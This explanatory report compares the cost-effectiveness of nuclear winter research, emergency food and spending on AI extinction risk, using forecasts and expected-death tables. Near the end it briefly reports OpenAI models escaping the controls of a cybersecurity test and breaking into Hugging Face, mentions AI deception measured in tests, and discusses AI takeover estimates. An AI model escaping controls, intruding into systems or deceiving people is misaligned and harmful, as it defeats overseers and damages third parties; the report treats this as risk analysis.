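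None of these reasons has much to do with how many deaths the money would avert. The search received about $4 million a year when averting an expected death cost hundreds of dollars, and $300 million in a single year after that cost had risen to tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

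## Nuclear winter research: a large harm whose size is disputed

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people with blast, burns and radiation. Smoke from the burning cities might then block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world and starve billions more, an effect called nuclear winter. Estimates of the deaths range from none to everyone on Earth, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford University notice for a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. Nobody can observe a nuclear winter in advance, and researchers disagree about whether the smoke would rise high enough to cause one.

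### From burning cities to failed harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence at the request of the US Congress. It traces the steps from nuclear explosions to famine and lists what is still unknown at each one.

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. Their heat ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires. But a blast can also put flames out, and researchers don't know how well rubble burns.
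2. The fires may merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a strong column of rising air, and produce soot. The amount depends on how much fuel a city contains, which researchers know less well for cities than for forests.
3. The rising air carries soot upwards. Rain soon removes most soot that stays below about 12 kilometres, but soot in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, can remain for years. Sunlight warms the soot and the air around it, which lifts it further. How high the smoke rises and how much rain removes on the way up are both highly uncertain.
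4. The soot dims the sun, so the land cools and rainfall declines. The size of the effect depends on the size and make-up of the particles.
5. Crops fail. Most crop models describe today's climate or a warmer one, so they may be unreliable for sudden cold.
6. People starve if food doesn't reach them, which depends on trade, rationing and how farmers respond.

The committee judged that the fires and the human response were the most uncertain steps, and warned that errors accumulate from one step to the next. There is much less dispute about the climate, and most studies agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

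### From the 1983 study to five billion deaths

In the early 1980s Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed that smoke from a nuclear war would severely damage the environment (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008, *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*). Toon, Richard Turco and three colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, extended the idea in a 1983 study known as TTAPS, after the authors' initials. It found that a war of several thousand megatons could cool land to between −15°C and −25°C. But the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out winds and most of the warming effect of the oceans. Later studies moderated the most extreme predictions but still predicted a catastrophe after a major war between the superpowers.

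Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others modelled a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They estimated that the war would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after wars of different sizes. The first three rows of the table show wars between India and Pakistan, and the last shows a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia.

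| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, cropland cools by almost 15°C and the loss reaches about 90%.

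These death tolls assume that countries stop trading food, people use up all stored food in the first year, and farmers don't switch crops. Under those assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people, but there would still be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally around the world, wasted none at home and ate all the grain now fed to livestock. Perfect sharing during a famine is very optimistic, but the toll depends heavily on human behaviour. With 150 million tonnes, sharing could not save everyone, because the world's food supply would fall by more than 70%.

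The soot figures are also assumptions. The 150-million-tonne scenario has 4,400 weapons hitting cities. The largest scenario the National Academies' committee considered plausible has 2,000 warheads in total, and the committee wanted future studies to include targets outside cities. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, note that a 1990 estimate for a full-scale war ranged from 20 million to 290 million tonnes of soot, yet most later studies used 150 million.

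Cheung and colleagues simulated the effects of soot with a climate model that nobody had used to study nuclear winter before. Doubling the soot from 12 million to 24 million tonnes put 2.6 times as much into the layer of the atmosphere where it lasts for years. The cooling six to fifteen years later more than tripled, to about 0.6°C. Halving the soot estimate can therefore reduce the long-term harm by much more than half. After the smallest injection, the planet's surface warmed by about 0.4°C in the first summer before the longer cooling began.

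### Whether the soot gets high enough

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot they would send up. The team worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, and modelled the same war between India and Pakistan with 100 small bombs. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that Robock's group had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres. The cooling was slight and lasted at most five years, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

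When the team instead put 5 million tonnes of soot into its climate model at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, the model gave much the same cooling as earlier studies, so the dispute is about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also attributes the two groups' opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

Robock's group objected that the simulation was unrealistic, and the Los Alamos team answered in 2019 in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*.

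| Objection from Robock's group | Los Alamos reply |
|---|---|
| The simulated area had too little fuel, like a suburb instead of a city centre | New simulations covered a range of fuel loads |
| The wind was too strong for a firestorm | At 2.4 metres a second, the wind was weak enough for one |
| The model left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, which would lift the smoke higher | This needs more research |
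| The fires ran for only 40 minutes | Most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere rises early |

The Los Alamos team agreed that the fire in its original simulation was not a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. A firestorm did form in the new simulations when the fuel load was high enough.

The missing heat from water vapour is the most serious gap, since the Los Alamos team accepts that it matters. But including it would not necessarily prove Robock's group right, because the same moisture could produce rain that washes the soot out. The National Academies' committee called that process a major unknown.

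A third group modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, published in 2020. According to ZME Science, the group found that the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs burned dense city centres, but that there would be little or no effect if they burned suburbs. This suggests that each side could be right about some cities.

Ross argues that scientists' employers have shaped the debate. University and civilian scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, which would make a nuclear first strike suicidal for the attacker, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly played the danger down. The 2020 study doesn't fit this pattern, because it came from Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory. Both sides have interests, and settling the question requires finding out how real cities burn.

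The Los Alamos result is also weak evidence about a much larger war, because it concerns 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, whereas Xia's worst case has 4,400 bombs of 100 kilotons. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a forum post, suggests that about 100 firestorms might be enough for a serious nuclear winter, so the danger would remain even if most bombs failed to start a firestorm.

### Two official reviews

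The National Academies published their review in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and largely avoided choosing between the rival groups. It recommended that US agencies organise projects in which many teams run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming. But it did not prioritise its many recommendations, which makes the review less useful to a funder with a few million dollars.

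The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024, and its report is due in 2027 (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The UN last carried out a broad study of the subject in 1988. In a General Assembly committee vote, 144 countries supported the panel, only France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it, and the United States abstained (Reaching Critical Will, *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, 2024). The 21-member panel covers fallout, health, farming and the economy as well as climate. Its chair briefed governments on its progress in October 2025 (Cetto, 2025).

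The panel had not yet published its report in late 2026, but the subject was drawing new attention. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, held a workshop in Stockholm in June and published the resulting papers in November as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

### Who pays for the research

Much of the recent money came from two philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $2.98 million in 2017 and $3 million in 2020 to support Robock and Toon's work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave $3.56 million for research on nuclear war in 2022, including $1 million for the same two scientists. These grants total about $9.5 million over six years, and 73% of that went to Robock and Toon, who are on one side of the dispute. The US National Science Foundation has also supported Robock's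 group.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, helped pay for the Los Alamos study and, according to the National Academies, paid for their review. Ross notes that the weapons laboratories have far more resources than universities but do not work with the university scientists who study the same question. A funder who wanted an answer both sides would accept might pay them to agree on a test beforehand.

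By comparison, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine countries with nuclear weapons spent about $100 billion on them in 2024. At that rate, they spend $9.5 million in about 50 minutes. A lack of money is therefore not what prevents governments from finding out what their weapons would do, though the comparison doesn't show how much research is worth funding.

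### How likely is nuclear war?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so rival countries have had nuclear weapons for about 77 years without using them in war. The chance of going 77 years without such use is 93% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, 46% if it is 1% and 10% if it is 3%. The record is good evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%.

Two other problems make the record even less useful. The risk changes with arsenals, leaders and relations between countries, and the United Nations considers it higher now than at any time since the depths of the Cold War, but gives no number. A full-scale war might also have left few people to compile statistics, so people looking back would tend to see a peaceful record even if the risk had been high.

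Analysts therefore use other methods. In 2008, Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, counted one Cuban missile crisis in about 50 years, a rate of 2% a year. He guessed that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled how false alarms might lead the United States or Russia to launch by mistake. In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence, expert surveys and forecasts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and experts an 8% chance, that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The table converts these results, and Ord's 5% a century, into yearly chances.

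| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a Cuban-style crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | US–Russian war caused by a false alarm | About 1%, with a very wide range |
| Rodriguez | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Rodriguez | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | War that kills over 10% of humanity | 0.05% |
| Experts in the tournament | War that kills over 10% of humanity | 0.1% |
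| Ord | Full-scale war | 0.05% |

Some of the estimates differ because they cover different events. A single bomb dropped on a battlefield counts as nuclear war for Rodriguez but not for Ord. The remaining differences come from judgement, since even Hellman's calculation takes only one of its three numbers from history.

Multiplying three of the yearly chances by Xia's figures for the largest war shows how much the dispute about soot matters.

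| Yearly chance of full-scale war | Expected annual deaths from direct effects only | Expected annual deaths if 5.3 billion starve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 72,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.05% | 180,000 | 2.7 million |
| 0.5% | 1.8 million | 27 million |

If the annual probability of nuclear war is 0.05%, it kills fewer people a year on average than malaria if nobody starves, and more than four times as many if 5.3 billion do. The middle column is too low even if Los Alamos is right about the soot. A limited exchange could still make food prices soar and water and power systems fail, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*.

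In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet compared 17 threats to health up to 2100 in disability-adjusted life years. Nuclear war and malicious use of AI ranked highest (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). The commission included nuclear famine, so its figure for nuclear war also depends on soot estimates, which remain unsettled.

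### When a study is worth buying

Research on nuclear winter does not feed anybody, but it can show whether preparing for one is a good use of money. Its value in this case is

value of a study = chance that it changes the decision × gain from the change − cost

Suppose a funder has $1 billion and could either buy bed nets, which would save 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, or prepare factories to make emergency food. The funder puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 20 years at 1%. If the war caused a severe nuclear winter, 5 billion people would starve without the factories, and the factories would save 1% of them, or 50 million. If a severe winter were certain to follow the war, the factories would save an expected 500,000 lives. But the funder thinks there is only a 20% chance that it would, which reduces the figure to 100,000 and makes nets the better choice.

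A study of city fires costs $5 million, enough to save 1,000 lives with nets. It has a 10% chance of raising the funder's probability from 20% to 90%, in which case the factories would save an expected 450,000 lives, 250,000 more than nets. In the other 90% of cases, the funder becomes more doubtful and buys nets as planned. The study therefore saves an average of 10% × 250,000 = 25,000 additional lives, 25 times as many as nets would save for the same money, even though it probably won't change the funder's decision. It would be worth funding as long as it had more than a 1-in-250 chance of changing the decision that much.

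The same study would be worthless to this funder if the factories could save only 0.3% of the starving. They would then save 150,000 expected lives even if a severe winter were certain, so no result could make them better than nets. Another climate simulation that starts with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere is also unlikely to change anyone's mind, because Los Alamos and Robock's group already agree on roughly what would happen. Better evidence on whether burning cities can push soot above the rain could change minds, if it is accurate enough that the funder doesn't have to shrink it back towards a sceptical prior.

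Like an asteroid survey, nuclear winter research might lower the estimated risk without making anybody safer. But it could also change the danger itself, because governments decide whether to fight. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) say better knowledge of the consequences would inform decisions, including how to write and evaluate war plans. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, credit the research with already making the world safer. If it lowered the yearly chance of full-scale war from 0.05% to 0.0495%, and such a war would starve 5.3 billion people, it would save about 27,000 expected lives a year. Nobody can measure an effect that small, though, and a reassuring result might make leaders slightly more willing to take risks.

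### Emergency food

David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane or hydrogen. In 2016 he and Joshua Pearce estimated that planning, research and development for such foods would cost at most $400 per life saved, less than a tenth of what the best charities spend to save a life. They assumed a 1% chance each year of losing about 10% of the world's food production, through a volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war or several bad harvests at once, and expected such a loss to kill about 500 million people.

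These inputs imply 5 million expected deaths a year, about eight times as many as malaria causes. The 1% annual chance is hard to check. Crop yields have not fallen by 7% since records began in 1961, but even with a 1% chance each year, there is about an even chance of seeing no such fall in that time.

The figure of 500 million deaths is more doubtful. The smallest war Xia models would reduce crop calories by 7%, and would leave 255 million people without food only if trade stopped. The remaining food would be enough for everyone if it were shared evenly. Most deaths after a loss of this size would therefore come from high prices and export bans, and a new food would prevent them only if the poorest people could afford it.

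The programme could still cost less per death prevented than nets if the estimate contains some of these errors, but not if it contains all of them. If the yearly chance is five times lower than Denkenberger and Pearce assumed and the programme prevents a third as many deaths, the $400 becomes $6,000, slightly more than nets cost.

The case is stronger for a full-scale nuclear winter, when sharing would not be enough. The next table shows what a 20-year, $100 million programme would have to achieve to match charities that save a life for $5,000, assuming a severe winter would starve 5 billion people.

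| Yearly chance of full-scale war | Chance that it causes a severe winter | Expected deaths from famine over 20 years | Share the programme must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20% | 10 million | 0.2% |
| 0.02% | 20% | 4 million | 0.5% |
| 0.02% | 5% | 1 million | 2% |

Even in the most sceptical row, the programme would need to prevent only one death in 50, so the first $100 million looks like a good bet if the programme works at all. Whether it would work is the input with the least evidence behind it. Xia and colleagues thought it would be hard to switch to new foods quickly enough to help in the second year, and a government that had just fought a nuclear war might be unable to carry out a plan.

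In 2022 Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues compared emergency foods with research on AI safety by their effect on humanity's long-term future. In the version of their model based partly on a survey of researchers, they were about 86% confident that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on food would do more good than money spent on AI safety. That percentage is valid only if the model is right, and they warned that the long-run future is extremely hard to predict. Denkenberger leads an organisation that raises money for emergency foods.

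A funder could test the weakest input fairly cheaply by paying a paper mill to switch to making sugar, then measuring how long the change takes, how much the sugar costs and whether people can live on a diet that includes it.

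## What the cases imply for spending on AI risk

Emergency food factories guard against a war that probably won't happen in the next 20 years, and asteroid surveys and vaccine research guard against events that are unlikely in any one year. An AI catastrophe may be more likely. Some people who build AI systems think there is at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everybody within a decade. Others in the field, such as the researcher Yann LeCun, put the chance below one in 10,000, according to Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

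### Forecasts since 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked superforecasters and experts about AI as well as nuclear war. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a forum post, lists the answers. Superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. (The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.)

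Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts came closer, but this is little reason to trust them more on extinction, because across the 38 questions with known answers, people's accuracy had no clear link with how worried they were about the long run.

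Newer forecasts depend on how fast people expect AI to advance. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

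People inside the AI companies have given much higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people want), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10% (Hall 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell 2026) reports that he considers the current risk low, so his concern is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

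Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects the danger sooner. In a November lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a takeover, AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. He later said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

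A takeover might not kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he does not say how many. If a takeover had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a 10% chance of takeover in the coming year would mean 82 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes.

The table converts the other forecasts into expected annual deaths, assuming a population of 8.2 billion and a risk spread evenly over the period. It includes a March 2026 figure that Growiec and Prettner took from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

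| Forecast | Event | Chance | Expected annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 400,000 |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 3.2 million |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | 3.3 million |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% | At least 220,000 |
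| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% | At least 1.2 million |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everybody within ten years | Over 10% | Over 86 million |

The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction implies an average of about two-thirds as many deaths a year from AI as from malaria. Hubinger's estimate implies about 140 times as many. All of these chances are far too large for the dispute about Pascal's mugging to matter, and Hubinger's 10% chance in a decade is not a low probability.

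The estimates also depend on whom researchers ask. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question for an audience at Harvard, partly because worried people were more likely to attend. Surveying experts does not fully solve this problem. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety.

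### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they considered three ways of estimating one. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there have been no AI extinctions and no events similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, which nobody has for advanced AI. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check how good a forecaster is at judging events that happen once or never. They added that a government owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a guess many reasonable people reject is a poor reason.

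The tournament supports their point about judgement. Estimates of the average pandemic toll differ ninefold, while Hubinger's figure is more than 200 times the superforecasters'. But the argument undermines low estimates as much as high ones. A government that ignores every forecast must still choose a budget, and a budget of zero makes sense only if the risk is very small or money cannot reduce it. Sunstein's conditions for planning around the worst case also seem to apply, at least for precautions that cost comparatively little.

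Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals have become more ambitious. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it could become able to improve itself. They still expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which would limit the speed of change. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, and consider resilience the most neglected.

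Better-protected computer networks and stronger hospitals would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival, so a funder can pay for them without first deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is. But they would do little against the takeover Christiano describes, in which nobody can stop the AI systems. Someone who thinks such a takeover is likely will want to spend more on alignment, or on slowing AI down.

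### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, leaves future generations out of his main calculation.

Jones starts with COVID-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In the same proportion, Americans would give up 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years, to avoid a 1% risk of death from AI. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size.

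In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep moving money to safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they consumed it. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, then satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so the formula resembles Parson's correction to Posner. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of annual consumption per person, it is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

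In the full model, Jones assumes that money can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. If the danger arrives in ten years, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year until then. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP a year, and 65% of the simulations recommended at least 1%. The recommendation was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones for Stanford.

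These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be that the model counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, and Jones notes that the best budget is zero when the risk is 0.1%. His baseline would therefore give zero, as would most of his simulations. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and the best budget at a risk of 10% is 15.8% of GDP a year.

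The case for spending at least 1% of GDP is much stronger for someone who agrees with Hubinger than for someone who thinks the risk is 1%. It is also stronger if the benefits extend beyond Americans alive today. One of Jones's variations adds one future generation, which triples the value at stake and would justify some spending even at a 1% risk.

### Objections from other economists

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones for taking on the topic but questioned the effectiveness figure of 0.01. It is much less clear what spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety would achieve than it was for staying at home in the pandemic. Lashkari also warned that surveys may exaggerate the risk, because people tend to overstate small probabilities and their answers depend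 on how a question is framed.

He also objects that Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development, when most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how AI develops. Investment in AI was then about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's minimum safety budget would have been as large as all of that investment. A government might achieve more by changing how companies spend their own money than by adding a budget of the same size. It could also revise its budget as it learns more, which a model with a single decision leaves out.

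Spending on asteroid defence suggests that governments would spend far less than Jones's figures. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calculated that about $3 billion of US spending had lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. This reduction is equivalent to saving about 4,000 expected American lives at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she took from Jones. The calculation shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may be less than they should. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk.

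### What $1 billion would have to achieve

A donor can compare AI safety with bed nets without a model of the whole economy. The necessary reduction in the chance of human extinction is

reduction = money spent ÷ (cost per death averted × population)

At $5,000 per death averted, $1 billion spent on malaria nets would save 200,000 lives. To save as many expected lives in a world of 8.2 billion people, the same sum spent on AI risk must lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.0024 percentage points, or 1 in 41,000. The next table shows what share of the risk the money would have to remove.

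| Chance that AI causes extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to match bed nets |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.64% |
| 3% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.024% |

These shares look small, but the effect of the money might be small too. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion would lower a 0.1% chance of extinction by at least 0.001 percentage points, which is at least 1% of the risk. If $1 billion would also remove 1% of a larger risk, AI safety beats nets whenever the chance of extinction is above about 0.24%, as it is in every row of the table.

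On Jones's far less favourable curve, $1 billion removes about one 90,000th of the risk, so nets would save more lives even if extinction were otherwise certain. The curve is meant for spending on the scale of whole economies, and the first billion would probably do much better than it implies. Still, the two assumptions about effectiveness differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, a wider gap than the one between the extinction forecasts in the earlier table.

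Nobody can yet measure which is closer to the truth. Researchers would need tens of thousands of copies of the world, some with the programme and some without, to observe a reduction of 1 in 41,000 directly. Asking forecasters before and after the programme wouldn't work, because they would have to distinguish a 3% chance from a 2.9976% chance.

Researchers can measure, for example, how often an AI model deceives people in a test, but they do not know how much halving that rate would lower the chance of extinction. A technique that works on today's models may also fail on more capable ones. Some safety work could even increase the risk. Christiano helped invent a way of training AI on human feedback while he led alignment work at OpenAI. The method makes models better at following instructions, but that also makes them more useful products and may have drawn more money into the race to build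 them.

This overlap makes it hard to say how much the world spends on AI safety. Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020, according to the forum post on the tournament. The total must be much higher now, because AI companies have large safety teams and governments have set up testing institutes, but it depends on how much product work one counts. If it has reached $1 billion a year, which is 20 times the top of Ord's range, Jones's minimum is still 310 times as much. In January 2026 he told Gilson that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

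As with vaccines, a government can justify spending more easily than a donor can. Using the superforecasters' figures, the post estimated that removing 1% of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 would be worth up to $8.4 billion to the United States. If that reduction cost $1 billion, the benefit would be up to about eight times the spending.

### Which lessons carry over

Pandemic preparedness was underfunded before 2020 partly because its benefits were shared and hard for voters to see. AI safety has the same problem. Chevalier expects countries to free-ride, since research that prevents extinction protects those that paid nothing for it. She also doubts that the public can judge whether a government is spending enough when the probability of disaster is so uncertain.

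Countries' scores for laboratories and emergency operations were poor predictors of their COVID-19 deaths, so a funder should be wary of judging AI safety by the number of researchers or published plans. Vaccine development was a better investment because researchers could measure, before a pandemic began, how quickly they could develop a vaccine.

Computer security at AI companies might be the nearest equivalent. Christiano says unsophisticated intruders recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their work on algorithms. He wants the companies to stop improving those algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least several months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and race ahead. A company can test its security improvements by hiring people to try to break in, but that does not show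 how much the improvements lower the chance of extinction.

Asteroid surveys are the best evidence that early research can be a bargain, since the first survey was far more cost-effective than later ones would be. If AI safety is still at an early stage, its first few billion dollars could also achieve far more than later ones. But AI researchers, unlike astronomers, don't know exactly what to look for and have no list of dangers that they can complete.

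The nuclear winter case suggests paying for a study that could change a larger decision. Suppose a donor with $1 billion thinks there is a 20% chance that AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 20,000, and an 80% chance that it would achieve nothing. Safety work would save an average of 82,000 lives and nets would save 200,000, so the donor buys nets. Now suppose a $10 million study could show which possibility was true. There is a 20% chance it would find that safety work saves 410,000 lives, and the donor would then switch and save 210,000 more lives than with nets. The study would therefore save an average of 42,000 extra lives, compared with 2,000 if the $10 million went to nets.

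Such a study is hard to design because an experiment on current AI models leaves open how their successors will behave, whereas an experiment on city fires can settle much of the argument about soot. The donor would also want independent researchers to run it. AI companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own products, similar to that of nuclear weapons laboratories that have studied the effects of their weapons.

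### Where AI is different

Pandemics have a long though incomplete record of past events, and astronomers can count asteroids. Even for nuclear war, there is a 77-year record without one. There has never been an AI catastrophe, and the years without one provide very little evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

Smaller accidents may provide some evidence. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters expect such an event to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happens. But people already disagree about what AI incidents mean. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an AI company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said incidents like this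 had helped persuade him to speak out. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher quoted by Hall, regards the incidents so far as mostly security failures, which people have spent decades learning to handle.

The risk is also changing unusually fast. In April 2026, the best AI model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, and experts expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May a model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A safety test for AI may therefore be out of date within months, whereas a catalogue of asteroid orbits is good for about a century. This gives a funder reason to pay for methods that will also work on later models, and to spend sooner if the greatest danger is close.

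The most important difference between AI risk and asteroid risk is that companies are creating the AI risk and making money from it. Jones describes these companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each may think it safer to stay in the race because the others will continue anyway. More research money would not remove the incentive to keep racing.

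A government could also make companies pay for the harm they cause, require safety tests, or tax the chips used to train AI and spend the proceeds on safety research, an idea Jones has raised. These measures might cost taxpayers very little. But Chevalier warns that if one country restricts development, others that want the economic benefits might take more risks. Restrictions could also delay medical advances that would save lives, and a full comparison has to include the deaths caused by the delay.

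### Deaths caused by delay

Jones examined this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), before his paper on safety spending. In the version that Lashkari summarises, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People can stop using AI at any time, and they should do so once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the 10% gain to the 1% risk. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption at first, and this multiple rises as people get richer.

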